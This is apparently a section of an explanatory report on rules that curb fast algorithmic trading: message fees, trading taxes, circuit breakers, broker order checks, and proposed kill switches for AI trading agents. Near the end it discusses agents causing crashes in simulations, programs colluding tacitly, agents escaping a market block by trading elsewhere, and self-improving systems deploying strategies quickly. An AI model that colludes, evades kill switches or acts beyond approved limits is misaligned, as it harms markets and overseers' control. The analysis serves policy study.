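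In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging firms partly by the number of messages they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that messages fell by about 30% and bid-ask spreads widened by about 9%. The same month, Italy's main stock exchange began charging firms that sent more than 100 orders for each trade. Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that fewer shares were on offer afterwards, so larger trades moved prices further.

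These charges slowed the programs down but also hurt the people who traded with them. The minimum fee on the Base blockchain worked better because the bots' failed attempts were useless to everyone else. On a stock exchange, the same kind of message may be part of a spoof or a market maker's honest update, and a flat charge applies equally to both.

Italy went further in 2013 with a tax of 0.02% on the value of orders that a firm changed or cancelled within half a second, if these made up more than 60% of its orders. At that rate, cancelling an order for €50,000 costs €10. The law exempts market making, which avoids the problem seen in Canada but leaves much high-frequency trading untaxed. France has a similar tax with a similar exemption, and it applies only to firms operating in France.

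Taxes on trades affect a wider range of trading. France has taxed purchases of shares in large French companies since August 2012, at first at 0.2%. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann (2017) found that trading fell, shares became harder to trade, and long-term investors ended up holding more of them. They found no sign that the tax improved the market by driving out harmful traders.

But the tax applies only to shares a buyer still holds at the end of the day. A firm whose program buys 10,000 shares and sells them a second later owes nothing, so the tax mostly affects people who keep their shares. A tax on every trade would affect the fast firms, but some of them are market makers, who would pass on the cost.

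Even a heavy tax may not end sniping. Taiwan taxes every sale of shares at 0.3%, with a reduced rate for market making, according to Indriawan and colleagues. In their example, a share priced near NT$298 moves in steps of NT$0.50, or about 0.17%, so a two-step jump covers the full tax. Despite the tax, market makers' losses to better-informed traders rose by more than a third when continuous trading began.

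### Halting a falling market

A circuit breaker halts or limits trading after a large price move. The most famous success is the five-second pause in futures trading in 2010, after which buyers returned almost at once.

US exchanges now use two main kinds of circuit breaker. A market-wide breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. A separate rule for single shares blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. Taiwan has a similar rule for single shares. The Taiwan Monthly says the exchange postpones a trade that would move a share's price more than 3.5% from its recent average.

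The single-share rule caused trouble on 24 August 2015. US shares opened sharply lower after steep falls in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, mostly on that morning's opening trades. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell about 26%, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the price falls below that value, they buy the fund and sell the shares it holds. They couldn't do this safely when many of those shares were paused or had not yet opened, so they withdrew, and the funds fell further.

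The bands then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund holds shares worth $100 but reopens at $80 after a pause. With a 10% band, its price can rise only to $88 before reaching the limit, which can trigger another pause even though the price is moving toward the value of its holdings. Exchanges later changed how they reopen paused shares to prevent this.

China's experience was worse. Under a rule that took effect on 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on the first day, with the fall reaching 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of the restart, and the market closed after less than a quarter of an hour of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

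A circuit breaker can draw prices toward the limit that triggers it, which economists call a magnet effect. An investor who needs to sell today and sees the index down 5% has to sell before trading halts at 7%, and everyone else in the same position knows it. Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that even rational investors can behave this way. In their model, a breaker makes prices more volatile as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely.

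The Chinese breaker was only one reason for the fall. The currency was weakening, a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and prices kept falling later that month without the breaker. But the speed of the second fall on each day is hard to explain without the breaker.

In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and each time the US circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes. On none of those days did the index fall 13%, the next limit. A group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and had not drawn prices toward the limit. The group was judging its own members' system, but the comparison with China is still useful. The US limits were six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, and were far less likely to be triggered on an ordinary bad day.

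A halt works best if it gives people time to find out something useful, such as whether a price is an error or a headline is false. If investors just want to sell, the prospect of a halt gives them a reason to sell before it starts. A halt also has to cover everything closely connected to the halted investment, as the trading of funds in August 2015 showed.

### Checks inside the firm

Checks on orders before they reach the market are meant to catch errors like Knight Capital's software failure and Citigroup's mistyped order. In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to screen every order they send to an exchange, including their customers' orders. A broker must block orders that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes, and must control these checks itself. Before the rule, some brokers let fast customers send orders to exchanges without any screening.

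The rule was already in force when Knight's old code malfunctioned in 2012, and Knight became the first firm the SEC punished for breaking it. A legal duty to have good controls doesn't ensure that they work. But even imperfect limits help. In 2022, Citigroup's blocked more than half of the mistaken order.

EU rules that took effect in 2018 are more detailed. A firm must test a trading program in a separate environment before first using it and before any substantial change. Each year, it must check that its systems can handle twice the peak number of messages from the previous six months. It also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders, and a monitoring system that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing on algorithmic trading and AI.

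The EU duties suit programs that stay the same between tests. A reinforcement-learning program that adjusts itself after every trade may never make a single change that counts as substantial, yet behave very differently after a month. A program that calls an outside language model can change when the developer updates that model.

### A kill switch for AI agents

The Bank of England has begun to consider stopping many firms' trading programs at once. In an April 2026 letter to MPs, it said it was working with other countries to study how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

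In her June speech, Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes this as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. Computer Weekly reports that the Bank and its partners in the herding simulations were considering whether they needed circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

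A switch that stops only AI agents would need a way to identify their orders, and it would also stop any agents that were buying. Suppose agents want to sell 30,000 shares in a falling market and other traders want to sell 15,000. For each 1% fall in price, agents buy 6,000 shares and others buy 4,000. The table compares the outcomes with and without the agents, first for these figures and then for agents that want to sell only 20,000 shares.

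| Shares agents want to sell | Fall if everyone trades | Fall if agents are switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4.5% | 3.75% |
| 20,000 | 3.5% | 3.75% |

The switch helps only if agents account for a larger share of the selling than of the buying. In this example, they do 60% of the buying, so the switch helps if they do two-thirds of the selling but makes things worse if they do 57%. Regulators would have to know these shares within seconds during a crash. In 2010, many firms switched off their own programs for good reasons, and the loss of their bids made the crash worse.

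Limits on each agent avoid part of this problem. Wang and Saxena also tested two controls that operate outside the language model in their simulated market. One freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the model to respond, and the other sets a fixed limit on losses. These controls prevented the crash after the fake headline and removed the extra fall that agents had added to a crash like the one in 2010. The result held in 15 variations of the simulation. Brokers could enforce such limits with simple software, which makes the result encouraging, but it comes from the same simplified market as the crashes.

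Many firms don't have such controls yet. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. They also report that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chair Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents at registered brokers. The letter doesn't oblige any firm to change its agents.

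Several of these ideas are older than the agents. Most of the controls that Wissner-Gross proposed for advanced AI in 2011 now have some counterpart in finance:

| Proposal in 2011 | Closest trading rule |
|---|---|
| Artificially levelled trading environments | Batch auctions and speed bumps, on a few exchanges |
| Registration of AIs and their human maintainers | US developers of trading algorithms must register, and EU firms must record which algorithm made each decision |
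| Source code audits | The CFTC proposed easier access to firms' code in 2015 and dropped the plan in 2020 |
| Central recording of activity | A US database of orders and trades, which the SEC ordered in 2012 |
| Power to throttle or cut connections | Brokers' order checks and kill switches at firms and exchanges |
| Taxes on connections | Message charges in Canada and Italy |

The main gap is the lack of source-code audits. Trading firms objected that a leak would expose their most valuable secrets. An audit would also reveal less today than in 2011, because an inspector can learn little about what a neural network will do by reading its code. The other gap is the lack of a central authority like the one Wissner-Gross imagined, which could cut an AI's connections to the outside world. A broker or exchange can block only the orders that pass through it, so an agent shut out of the stock market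 could still trade cryptocurrencies on exchanges in other countries.

### Which of the five claims the rules reach

Of the measures here, only batch auctions and one-sided speed bumps could remove the reason for rivals to keep getting faster. Circuit breakers, order checks and kill switches can limit a crash and its harm to outsiders, but they may not affect the competition that preceded it.

Taxes and message charges bear only weakly on the claim about resources. They make some kinds of trading less profitable, which would give firms less reason to spend on that trading, but no rule described here limits how many computers a firm may buy. Batch auctions could even shift spending from cables to computers, because a firm that can't win by arriving first has to offer a better price, and for that it needs a better forecast.

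These rules also mostly don't cover the claimed escalation from programs modelling one another. Bans on spoofing prohibit one way of exploiting a rival's predictions, but predicting a rival from public data is legal. In simulations, speculator programs learned to cooperate without making an agreement, and the lack of an agreement makes such cooperation legal in many cases.

No trading rule limits how quickly a firm's systems can improve themselves. The EU's testing duty comes closest. It requires a person chosen by senior management to approve each new program and each substantial change before it goes live, so a system that designs a strategy can't deploy it alone. The rule doesn't set a minimum time for this review, and a firm whose rivals approve new strategies every hour would have a reason to keep it short.
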